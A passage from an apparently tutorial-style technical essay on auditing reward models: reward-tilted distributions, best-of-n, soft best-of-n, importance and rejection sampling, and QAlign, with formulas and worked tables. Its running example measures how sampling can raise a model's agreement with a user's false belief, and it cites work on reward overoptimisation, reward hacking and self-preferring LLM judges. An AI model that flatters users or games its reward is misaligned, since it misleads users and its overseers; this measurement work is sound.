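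For example, a token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ has a log ratio of 11.5, while a word that rises from 10% to 50% has a log ratio of only 1.6. After weighting, the token's value is less than 0.000001 and the word's is 0.48. The log ratio alone behaves like a score, and the weighting brings it closer to a visible change in frequency. By the weighted measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. "Love" ranked just behind a formatting mark at the other end.

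### The base model's share

A tilted sample contains only what the base model can produce. If the base model never answers a legal question with a poem, the tilted sample won't contain one, however highly the reward model would score it. Most language models give every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is usually the number of samples. A trait that occurs once in 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and selecting or reweighting those responses can't add it.

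A trait that the base model always produces cannot become more common either. If an instruction-tuned model ends every answer with an offer of further help, every tilted sample will contain the offer, even if the reward model is indifferent to it or mildly dislikes it. The formula for the change in a yes-or-no trait's share contains the factor p · (1 − p), where p is the trait's share in the base model. This factor is zero when p is 0 or 1.

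The next table shows the effect of one fixed preference at different starting points. In each row, the average weight of responses with the trait is e (about 2.72) times that of responses without it.

| Share in the base model | Tilted share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.7% | +1.7 points |
| 10% | 23.2% | +13.2 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | +6.1 points |
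| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

If p is neither 0 nor 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the two average weights, which is 2.72 in every row. Measured in percentage points, the reward model's preference for the trait would wrongly appear stronger when p is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1.

Using odds does not entirely remove the base model's influence, though, because the average weights depend on which responses it writes with and without the trait. In the apology example, adding an apology to a given answer multiplies its weight by 1.35, but the odds of an apology across all responses are multiplied by 0.50. If a second base model produced each of the four responses 25% of the time, the same reward model would raise apologies from 50% to 57.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which changing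 only the base model turns a benefit into a harm.

### Reward models lean towards their parents

The two shares are harder to separate if the reward model and the base model are related. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether reward models favour text written by the models they were built from. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen models. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers ranked the scores for each prompt and averaged the ranks over the prompts.

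They could not make the eight models' responses equally good, but the comparison does not require it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama-based reward models give Llama's responses an average rank of 4.0 and Qwen's 3.6, where 1 is best, and Qwen-based ones give them 4.4 and 3.2. Both groups rank Qwen's responses higher, perhaps because they are better. But Qwen's lead is 0.4 places in the first group and 1.2 in the second, and better responses alone would not explain the difference of 0.8. We can't tell from the ranks how much of the 0.8 comes from each group.

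Malik and colleagues found a slight but statistically significant lean of this kind. Reward models from each family ranked that family's responses higher than other reward models did. The lean remained when they separated the reward models by preference data. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tülu comparisons, which include responses from a Tülu model, favoured Tülu's responses more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

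Results for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare responses, are more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested twenty of them and found that eight favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families even after a correction for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. One possible explanation for this favouritism is that judges give higher scores to predictable text, whoever wrote it, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites evidence that they do.

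The lean's effect on tilted sampling depends on the form it takes. If a reward model simply added half a point to everything its parent generated, the bonus would cancel when sampling from the parent alone, like any other constant. It would distort the result only if one pooled responses from several base models and tilted the mixture.

A bonus for predictable text would not cancel. Suppose the reward contains a term c · log π0(y|x), so that responses score higher if the base model is more likely to write them. The tilt multiplies each response's probability by an extra factor of π0(y|x)^(c/β). If c = β, this squares the base model's probabilities, so a response that was 10 times as likely as another becomes 100 times as likely, before the rest of the reward has any effect. The samples would become more typical of the base model, and a researcher could mistake the base model's tendencies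 for the reward model's preferences. The ranks in *RewardBench 2* compare whole language models, so a researcher cannot use them to distinguish this kind of bonus from a constant one.

### Separating the two shares

The basic control is to compare the tilted samples with untilted samples from the same base model, using the same prompts, temperature and length limit.

One can also pair each of several base models with each of several reward models. Four of each make sixteen combinations but need only four sets of responses, because every reward model can score the same stored text. For each combination, one records how much the tilt changes the odds of a trait. If a reward model raises the odds with all four base models, the preference probably belongs to the reward model. In the apology example, the odds would fall with one base model and rise with the other, which should prompt a closer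 look at what else differs between responses with and without an apology. Including base models from outside the reward model's own family also helps, since the lean towards the parent could otherwise affect every combination.

When a reward model and the language model it scores are built from different models, sampling results may not carry over to training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a Tülu model against three reward models built from Llama. In best-of-16 selection, these reward models had done better than any built from Tülu. But the policies trained against them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 54.1 before training. Nine of the Tülu-based reward models, trained on comparisons for similar prompts, led to averages of 59.5 to 60.7.

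If a trait is too rare or too common to measure, one can prompt the base model so that responses with and without the trait both appear often. For example, added instructions might ask for an apology in half of the samples and forbid it in the other half. The reward model should then score each response with the user's original prompt, since otherwise it might reward the response for following the added instruction. To measure sycophancy, one can similarly generate equal numbers of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user.

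Responses that a model is told to write in a certain way may differ from natural ones in other ways. One part of *RewardBench 2* includes both subtle factual errors that language models were told to make and errors they made without being told. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. An instruction also changes the base model's distribution, so a result from balanced samples is evidence about the reward model's scores but does not predict how often the trait would appear after training from the original base model.

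### Whether "preference" is the right word

One can object that a scoring function has no preferences, because it only turns a text into a number, without wanting or choosing anything. A high score for "freedom" as an answer to one question does not mean that the network values freedom. The word "preference" also suggests a stable attitude, which fits poorly with rankings that change in odd ways when the question changes from "best" to "worst".

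When people say a reward model prefers one response to another, they usually mean only that it consistently scores that response higher. Economists similarly use "preference" for an ordering of options, without any claim about feelings.

A reward model's preferences can't all be attributed to its raters, although the Bradley-Terry loss supports that view by training the model to predict their choices. Reward models with different parent models ranked words differently after training on the same comparisons. Since the raters' choices were identical, the difference must come from something other than those choices, and a developer would want to find it.

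The thin meaning fits pairwise and top preference well, because both depend only on the scores. Preference under tilting also depends on the base model, the prompts and β, so a claim that a reward model "prefers apologies" in this sense is incomplete without all three.

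## Best-of-n sampling as an approximation

Best-of-n sampling is a way to approximate the reward-tilted distribution without computing Z. It needs only base-model responses and their scores:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt independently from the base model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the base model, and a larger n gives a stronger tilt. Developers also use best-of-n to improve a model's responses. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even best-of-4 made people significantly more likely to prefer the model's responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on responses chosen this way.

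### The distribution it samples from

Let Q(y) be the reward quantile of a response y, meaning the share of base-model responses that score no higher than y does. Assume for now that no two responses tie and that the same response never comes up twice. Best-of-n returns y only if one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be y, each with probability π0(y), and the others all score lower with probability Q(y)^(n−1). The probability of y under best-of-n is therefore

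b(y) = n · Q(y)^(n−1) · π0(y)

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the same formula. With n = 4, best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a median response by 4 · 0.5³ = 0.5, and that of a response at the 90th percentile by 2.9. Only responses above the 63rd percentile gain probability, and with n = 32 this threshold rises to the 89th percentile.

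Best-of-n sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most n, whereas the exponential weight exp(r/β) has no such limit. If 1% of base-model responses have a trait, best-of-4 can raise its share to at most 3.9%, the chance that at least one of four draws has it.

For the change in a trait g, Shapira and colleagues give a covariance formula that closely resembles the one for the tilted distribution:

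(average of g under best-of-n) − (average of g under π0) = n · Cov(g, Q^(n−1))

The factor n · Q^(n−1) averages to one over the base model's responses, so there is no need to divide by Z. A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to lie in the top quantiles, and as n grows, the weight concentrates on a smaller fraction of responses at the top.

### KL divergence and win rate

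If one draws a response from the base model and looks up its quantile, the result is uniform between 0 and 1, since 30% of responses lie below the 30th percentile and so on. Under best-of-n, the quantile u of the returned response has density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log[b(y)/π0(y)], which equals log n + (n − 1) · log u. Integrating by parts shows that log u averages −1/n under this density, so

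KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n response outscores a fresh response from the base model. A response at quantile u wins with probability u, and the average of u over best-of-n responses is n/(n + 1). The same result follows without an integral, because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh response beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1).

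| n | KL from base model (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 4096 | 7.32 | 99.98% |

The KL divergence grows very slowly with n. Going from n = 32 to n = 4096 takes 128 times as many samples but adds only 4.8 nats. A divergence of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n can't imitate a model that has moved very far from its base.

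Neither formula contains the reward model, so a function that gave every text an arbitrary number would produce the same table. OpenAI accordingly treats the KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, separate from how well it worked. The KL divergence also doesn't show an auditor which traits changed. Gui and colleagues warn that policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently.

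### Repeated responses and ties

Many papers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output unless all n draws are the worse one, so the better output has probability 1 − 1/2^n. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula gives 2.50 nats at n = 32 and keeps growing.

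The exact probability of a response, still assuming that different responses have different scores, is

b(y) = Q(y)^n − Q⁻(y)^n

where Q⁻(y) is the share of base-model responses that score strictly lower than y. The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower. If y is very rare, Q and Q⁻ nearly coincide and the difference is close to n · Q^(n−1) · π0(y).

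The simpler formula overstates the divergence because it counts differences in weight within a single response. The responses can be placed in order of score on a scale from 0 to 1, each filling an interval as long as its base probability. The continuous derivation gives more weight to the upper end of an interval than to the lower end. But the whole interval is one response, so only its average weight matters, and averaging the weights can never raise a KL divergence.

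The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 32 is below 0.002 nats. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the formula is accurate for them at ordinary values of n. It is unreliable for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues found it to be loose even at n ≈ 20 when they asked an instruction-tuned Gemma model "What is the capital of France?"

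They suggest estimating the divergence from ε, the base model's probability of the response that best-of-n returned. A simple version averages log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε) over returned responses. This expression is close to log n when ε is far below 1/n, and to log(1/ε) when ε is far above it. For very rare responses, the simple version is almost one nat too high, which a refined version corrects. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support their conjecture that the refined estimate, like the simple one, is never too low on average, but they have not proved it.

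Their proof of the upper bound assumes that different responses never have exactly the same score, but it extends easily to ties. If ties are broken at random, tied responses keep their relative frequencies from the base model, so they can be treated as a single response. Ties matter most when scores are coarse, such as grades from 1 to 10. If a reward model gave every response the same grade, best-of-n sampling would produce the same distribution as the base model for any n.

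For the same reason, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). If a tie counts as half a win, the two-output model's win rate never exceeds 75%.

### Nearly optimal, but not the same distribution

Gui and colleagues ask which distribution has the highest win rate against the base model for a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average of the quantile Q, this is the KL-penalised problem with Q in place of the reward. The solution is π0(y) · exp(c · Q(y)), rescaled to add up to one, where c depends on how much divergence is allowed. Best-of-n has a win rate within one percentage point of this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimum wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%.

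Some other ways of selecting responses have a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. One is to keep sampling until a response reaches a score threshold that a share w of base-model responses reach. Beirami and colleagues show that this method has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the divergence of best-of-4, it wins 73.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

This near-optimality concerns a tilt by the quantile, whereas KL-penalised training aims for a tilt by the score. Best-of-n is also an exact exponential tilt, but its reward is log Q(y) and its β is 1/(n − 1). Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, squaring a set of positive scores or raising the top score from 4 to 400 wouldn't affect it, but could greatly change the reward-tilted distribution.

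Whether ignoring the size of score differences is a flaw depends on what the scores mean. Gui and colleagues argue for win rates because, if we know only which response people prefer, any increasing transformation of the reward fits those preferences equally well. They accept that win rates are the wrong measure when small and large wins should count differently. Bradley-Terry scores are closer to that case, because a larger gap predicts that a larger majority of raters will prefer the higher-scoring response.

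For many prompts the two distributions may still be similar. Suppose the scores of base-model responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average score by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). This matches the divergence of best-of-4 when β is about 0.89σ. At that β, tilting raises the average score by 1.13σ, compared with 1.03σ for best-of-4. For n = 32 the matching β is about 0.45σ, and the gains are 2.23σ for tilting and 2.07σ for best-of-32. The approximation gets much worse when a few responses score far above the rest.

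### Agreement under best-of-4

One of the four responses to the user with a false belief, the odd praise, is such an outlier. From the lowest score to the highest, the responses' cumulative base probabilities are 0.50, 0.79, 0.99 and 1. The probability that best-of-4 returns the agreement is therefore 0.79⁴ − 0.50⁴ = 0.3895 − 0.0625, or 32.7%. The last column of the table shows a tilt with nearly the same KL divergence as best-of-4.

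| Response | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correction | 1.0 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 29.0% | 22.3% |
| Agreement | 1.5 | 29.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Long correction | 2.0 | 20.0% | 57.1% | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Odd praise | 4.0 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Average reward | | 1.38 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
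| Win rate | | 50% | 77.4% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Best-of-4 makes agreement more common, while both tilts make it less common. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so agreement benefits from outscoring the short correction, which makes up half of the base model's responses, even though its lead is only half a point. The exponential weight depends on the size of the lead, so it favors agreement only slightly over the correction and favors praise much more. At nearly equal KL divergence, best-of-4 wins more often and the tilt has the higher average reward.

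(The normal approximation fails badly here. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.47, which would suggest a matching β of about 0.4 instead of 0.78.)

The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues describe as exact is exact only if no single response has a sizeable probability. In this example, it predicts that agreement will rise by 9.7 percentage points, but the true rise is 3.7. The error is negligible for long responses, because they almost never repeat.

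The direction of the change also depends on n. Agreement's share is 37.4% under best-of-2, 32.7% under best-of-4, 27.6% under best-of-5 and 14.8% under best-of-8. An auditor who tried only n = 4 would find that the reward model makes agreement more common, but trying only n = 8 would show the opposite.

An auditor should therefore first decide what the samples are meant to predict. If a developer plans to serve best-of-n responses to users or fine-tune a model on them, the auditor should study best-of-n with the same n. For KL-penalised training, the ideal result is the exponential tilt, and best-of-n can be wrong about whether a trait rises or falls. As a check, the auditor can weight the same scored responses by exp(r/β) without drawing more samples. If a trait rises at several values of n and of β, the reward model probably favours it with this base model. If the results disagree, the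 highest-scoring responses are worth reading because they may include something like the odd praise.

### Soft best-of-n

A small change to the procedure makes it take the size of score differences into account. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the first two steps but chooses among the n responses at random, picking response i with probability

exp(r(x, y_i)/β) / [exp(r(x, y_1)/β) + … + exp(r(x, y_n)/β)]

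As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring response. As β grows without limit, all n responses become equally likely to be picked, which is the same as sampling from the base model. With β fixed, the output distribution approaches the reward-tilted distribution as n increases. Ordinary best-of-n with a fixed n has no such guarantee.

The paper also shows how fast this happens. Let CV be the coefficient of variation of the weights exp(r/β) under the base model, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. For the tilted distribution q and the soft best-of-n distribution s,

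KL(q ‖ s) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. In the four-response example, CV² is 1.29 at β = 1, so 100 samples give a bound of 0.013 nats. At β = 0.5, where the praise dominates the weights, CV² is 34.5, and reaching the same bound takes about 27 times as many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper gives the simpler bound sinh²(1/(2β))/n. Under this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats at β = 0.1 takes about 550,000 samples per prompt.

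Soft best-of-n can still mislead when n is small. At n = 4 and β = 1, it raises the frequency of the agreement from 29% to 30.8%, while the tilt it approximates lowers it to 27.8%. It returns the praise only 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% under the tilt, because most batches of four contain no praise.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different variant, Best-of-Poisson, which still picks the highest-scoring response but makes the number of samples random. The number of samples, n, is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaging n · u^(n−1) over the possible values of n gives a response at quantile u the weight (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)), which is nearly exponential in u. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds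 that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that Best-of-Poisson can substitute for the result of RLHF. They assume uniform rewards and say this loses little generality, since the scores can be transformed to be roughly uniform. That transformation replaces each score with its quantile, so Best-of-Poisson approximates a tilt by rank, close to the win-rate optimum of Gui and colleagues. It is therefore no more sensitive than ordinary best-of-n to how far the praise outscores the other responses.

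### One pool of samples for every n

A trait can rise at one n and fall at another, so one usually wants to plot it against n over the whole range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for instance, tracks how the score from a second, "gold-standard" reward model changes with harder optimisation against the first, and finds that this score can start to fall. A single pool of N scored responses to a prompt is enough to estimate the result for every n up to N, so drawing new batches for each n would waste a lot of sampling.

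Any n responses from the pool are themselves n independent draws from the base model, so one can average the best-of-n result over all possible subsets of size n. There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The response in position i is the best of a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, its share of the subsets is

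weight of position i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The estimate for a trait is the weighted sum of the g(y_i), with each one multiplied by its weight. On average it equals the true best-of-n value, because every subset gives an unbiased estimate.

Take a pool of five responses in which the third and fourth from the bottom agree with the user:

| n | Lowest | Second | Third (agrees) | Fourth (agrees) | Highest | Estimated agreement |
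|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Tied responses share the weight of their positions equally. With many prompts, one computes a separate estimate for each prompt and then averages the estimates, as for the tilt.

Reusing the pool also gives a more precise estimate than cutting it into separate batches. A pool of 1,000 responses contains 250 separate batches of four, but for a trait unrelated to the score, the pooled estimate is about as precise as one from 440 batches. For n = 32, the pool contains 31 separate batches, and the pooled estimate is about as precise as one from 62. The precision still falls as n approaches the pool size N, and at n = N the estimate uses only one response per prompt. Estimates for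 neighbouring values of n share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when it is quite uncertain. The simplest way to check its shape is to draw a second pool.

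## Importance sampling and more exact samplers

Best-of-n keeps one response from each batch and discards the others. Importance sampling keeps every response and gives it a weight, so it suits an auditor who wants to know how common a trait is under the tilt. For each prompt, one

1. draws N responses from the base model,
2. scores them with the reward model,
3. gives response i the weight exp(r_i/β) and divides it by the sum of all N weights, which yields a share λ_i, and
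4. compares the trait's weighted frequency, the sum of λ_i · g(y_i), with its ordinary frequency in the same pool.

The division in step 3 takes care of the unknown Z, because the average weight in the pool is an estimate of Z. Statisticians call the method self-normalised importance sampling. (It is safest to subtract the pool's highest score from every score first. The shares stay the same, and exp(r/β) can no longer overflow when β is small.)

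As with best-of-n, one scored pool can be reused for a range of tilts. Changing β only requires recomputing the weights, and measuring another trait only requires labeling the stored responses for it.

### Bias and error bars

Suppose we draw a pool of 100 responses to the user with the false belief. On average it contains one response with odd praise, but 37% of pools contain none. From those pools, we estimate agreement's share at β = 0.5 to be about 28.5%, when its true share is 11.6%. The estimate is about right for pools with one odd praise response and too low for pools with several. It averages 16.4% over all pools, so it is biased.

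Soft best-of-N picks response i with probability λ_i, so the average estimate from pools of N responses equals the trait's frequency under soft best-of-N. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that this distribution is never further from the base model in KL divergence than the tilted distribution is. Small pools therefore tend to understate the overall tilt. The estimate for a single trait can still be off in either direction. For example, soft best-of-4 raised agreement although the full tilt lowers it.

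Once a pool is large enough to contain the responses that matter, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. For agreement at β = 1, the bias is about 0.3 percentage points with 100 responses and 0.04 with 1,000. One can check for it by splitting the pool in half and comparing the average of the two halves' estimates with the full pool's estimate. Halving the pool roughly doubles the bias, so the difference is about as large as the full pool's bias.

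For a single prompt, the standard error of the weighted frequency ĝ is approximately the square root of

Σ λ_i² · (g(y_i) − ĝ)²

With 1,000 responses at β = 1, this gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the frequency of agreement. The change from the base model is easier to estimate, with a standard error of about 1.0 point, because both frequencies come from the same pool and part of their noise cancels. The true change is −1.2 points, so 1,000 responses to this one prompt are too few to tell reliably whether agreement rises or falls.

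An audit normally averages the changes over many prompts. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of prompts, and it includes both the differences between prompts and the noise within each pool. If every pool is too small in the same way, adding prompts only narrows the interval around a biased average, and correcting the bias requires larger pools.

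A worse problem is that the formula for the single-prompt interval can only measure variation among responses in the pool. For example, if a pool has 51 short corrections, 20 long corrections, 29 agreements and no odd praise, the estimate for agreement at β = 0.5 is 28.4%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 38%. This interval misses the true value of 11.6%.

### Effective sample size

When a few responses have most of the weight, the other responses hardly affect the result. The usual measure of this is

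effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i = exp(r_i/β). It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single response has all the weight. As the pool grows, the effective share of the samples approaches 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. In the four-response example, 1,000 responses are worth about 436 at β = 1 and only 28 at β = 0.5.

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. At β = 0.5, the unlucky pool without any odd praise has an effective sample size of 57 out of 100, which looks adequate, but the true share at that tilt is under 3%.

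The tilt's KL divergence can also be estimated from the same weights, as log N minus the entropy of the shares λ_i. Phan and colleagues prove that the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2 (0.69 nats) on average, and their numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15 nats. The estimate can never exceed log N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses. If it is close to that limit, almost all the weight is on one response.

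### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt then raises the mean reward by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the base model, as in the comparison with best-of-n. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) and renormalizing shifts its mean but leaves its standard deviation unchanged, and the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

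For the effective sample size, we need the average weight, exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the average squared weight, exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second leaves

usable share = exp(−σ²/β²)

| σ/β (also the rise in mean reward, in standard deviations) | KL (nats) | Usable share | Effective size of 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 77.9% | 779 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36.8% | 368 |
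| 1.5 | 1.125 | 10.5% | 105 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

At σ/β = 2, the tilted distribution is centred two standard deviations above the base model's average reward. Half of its probability is on responses that make up 2.3% of the base model's output, or about 23 in a pool of 1,000. At σ/β = 3, it takes about 8,100 responses from the base model to get one effective sample.

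With an effective sample size of 18, the estimated frequency of a trait that half the responses have is uncertain by about 12 percentage points for one prompt. Averaging over 500 prompts would reduce this uncertainty to about half a point, but would not reduce the bias. The effective sample size calculated from an actual pool will usually be higher than 18, because responses with rewards about four standard deviations above the average contribute most to the average squared weight, and a pool of 1,000 rarely contains any.

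Best-of-19 has a KL divergence of 2.00 nats, almost the same as the tilt's, and raises the mean reward by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with 2 for the tilt. A pool of 1,000 responses estimates best-of-19 about as precisely as 100 independent best-of-19 draws would. Best-of-19 is easier to estimate than the tilt because it multiplies a response's probability by at most 19, and its scores spread only about half as widely as the base model's. The tilt's scores spread as widely as the base model's, so the tilt depends on some very rare responses.

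In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) found that the scores of many responses to the same prompt consistently formed two roughly normal humps, with all three of their reward models. They suspect that Bradley-Terry training causes this by separating preferred responses from rejected ones. Tilting moves each hump towards higher scores and also shifts probability from one to the other.

Suppose 90% of responses have scores centred on 0 and 10% have scores centred on 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At β = 1, the tilt raises the higher-scoring group's share from 10% to 86%. The formula for a single normal distribution with the same overall variance would give a usable share of 8.7%, but the true figure is 5.0%. It is therefore better to plan with the formula and then check the usable share using the actual weights.

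### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution, but it requires an upper bound R on the reward. The sampler draws a response from the base model, accepts it with probability exp([r(x, y) − R]/β), and otherwise tries again. The chance of drawing a given response and then accepting it is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the accepted responses are independent samples from the tilted distribution.

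The acceptance rate is the average weight divided by the largest allowed weight, exp(R/β). With R = 4 in the four-response example, it takes about 12 draws to get one accepted response at β = 1 and 59 at β = 0.5. If we knew only that scores stay below 6, we would need 7.4 and 55 times as many draws, respectively. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* that exact rejection sampling becomes infeasible for strong tilts.

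To estimate a frequency, weighting the whole pool is usually better than rejecting most of it. The effective share of the weighted samples is always at least as high as the acceptance rate, because the average squared weight can't exceed the average weight times the largest one. At β = 1, the effective share is 44% and the acceptance rate is only 9%. Rejection sampling has the advantage of producing unweighted responses that a person can read.

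Most reward models have no known upper bound, so people tend to guess R from a pilot sample. A response that scores above R would have an acceptance probability greater than one, so the sampler always accepts it. The samples then come from a tilt in which every score above R counts as R. An auditor whose pilot sample contained no odd praise might set R = 2. At β = 0.5, the praise would then make up 2.6% of the accepted responses instead of 59.3%, and agreement would make up 27.8% instead of 11.6%. The only warning would be a few scores above R, so the auditor should record them.

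Madhow and colleagues generate a response in stages and learn a separate bound for each stage. They deliberately let the estimated value exceed each bound with a small probability that the user chooses. On LLaDA, a language model that fills in tokens gradually instead of writing from left to right, their method matched best-of-n's results with 20–40% fewer queries when the prompt was fixed.

### Rewriting part of a response

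Importance and rejection sampling both wait for the base model to produce a high-scoring response by chance. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead starts with one response and changes it step by step. Faria and Smith use this approach in QAlign, which adapts a method that Faria had developed with other colleagues for machine translation. QAlign repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response y uniformly at random.
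2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending, giving a new response y′.
3. Accept y′ with probability min{1, exp([r(x, y′) − r(x, y)]/β) · |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length in tokens. Otherwise, stay at y.

If the new response is the same length as the current one and scores higher, QAlign always accepts it. If it is the same length but scores 0.5 lower, QAlign accepts it 61% of the time at β = 1 and 37% of the time at β = 0.5. Estimating a trait's frequency requires counting the current response again after each rejection. As the chain gets longer, the estimate approaches the trait's frequency in the tilted distribution.

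The base model writes the new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the rule. QAlign therefore needs only a reward model and a language model that can continue a given text, even through an API.

The factor |y|/|y′| corrects for the choice of position and is not a penalty on length. The chance of selecting a given position is 1 in 200 for a 200-token response but 1 in 400 for a 400-token response, which makes it harder for the chain to return from the longer response to the shorter one. Without the correction, the chain would visit each response in proportion to its tilted probability times its length. An auditor would then find a preference for length even if the reward model had none. A simple test for this kind of mistake is to give every response the same score and check that the chain reproduces the base model's trait frequencies.

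### QAlign's experiments

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on grade-school mathematics. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model, trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and generated 4,096 solutions per problem. They set β to 1 because this gave roughly 50% acceptance on a small tuning set. On the GSM8K benchmark, QAlign's error rate kept falling as it used more compute. Best-of-n did better for a while, but then its error rate began to rise.

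The second experiment was closer to ordinary RLHF. It used the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B as the base model and the general-purpose reward model from the same family, with β set to 0.5. Every method generated 1,024 responses per question. QAlign's final answer was the most common answer in its chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response that shared the most wording with the others. "Weighted vote" in the table is importance sampling followed by the same method of selecting an answer.

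| Method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Unweighted vote | 49.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Unweighted vote, model trained with direct preference optimisation | 55.8 | 45.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign beat the trained model on average because it led on MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The trained model was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

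These benchmarks measure how often the final answer was right, not whether the samples followed the tilted distribution. The comparison with the weighted vote is more informative because both methods target the same distribution for the same β, so they should choose the same answers with unlimited samples. Their averages differ by 7.9 points, so at least one method had not reached its target after 1,024 samples. Weighting made the vote much worse on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, which could happen if a few responses had nearly all the weight.

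QAlign rewrites half the response on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as independent sampling for the same number of samples. But its steps must run one after another, and a new β normally requires a new chain.

### When a chain has not mixed

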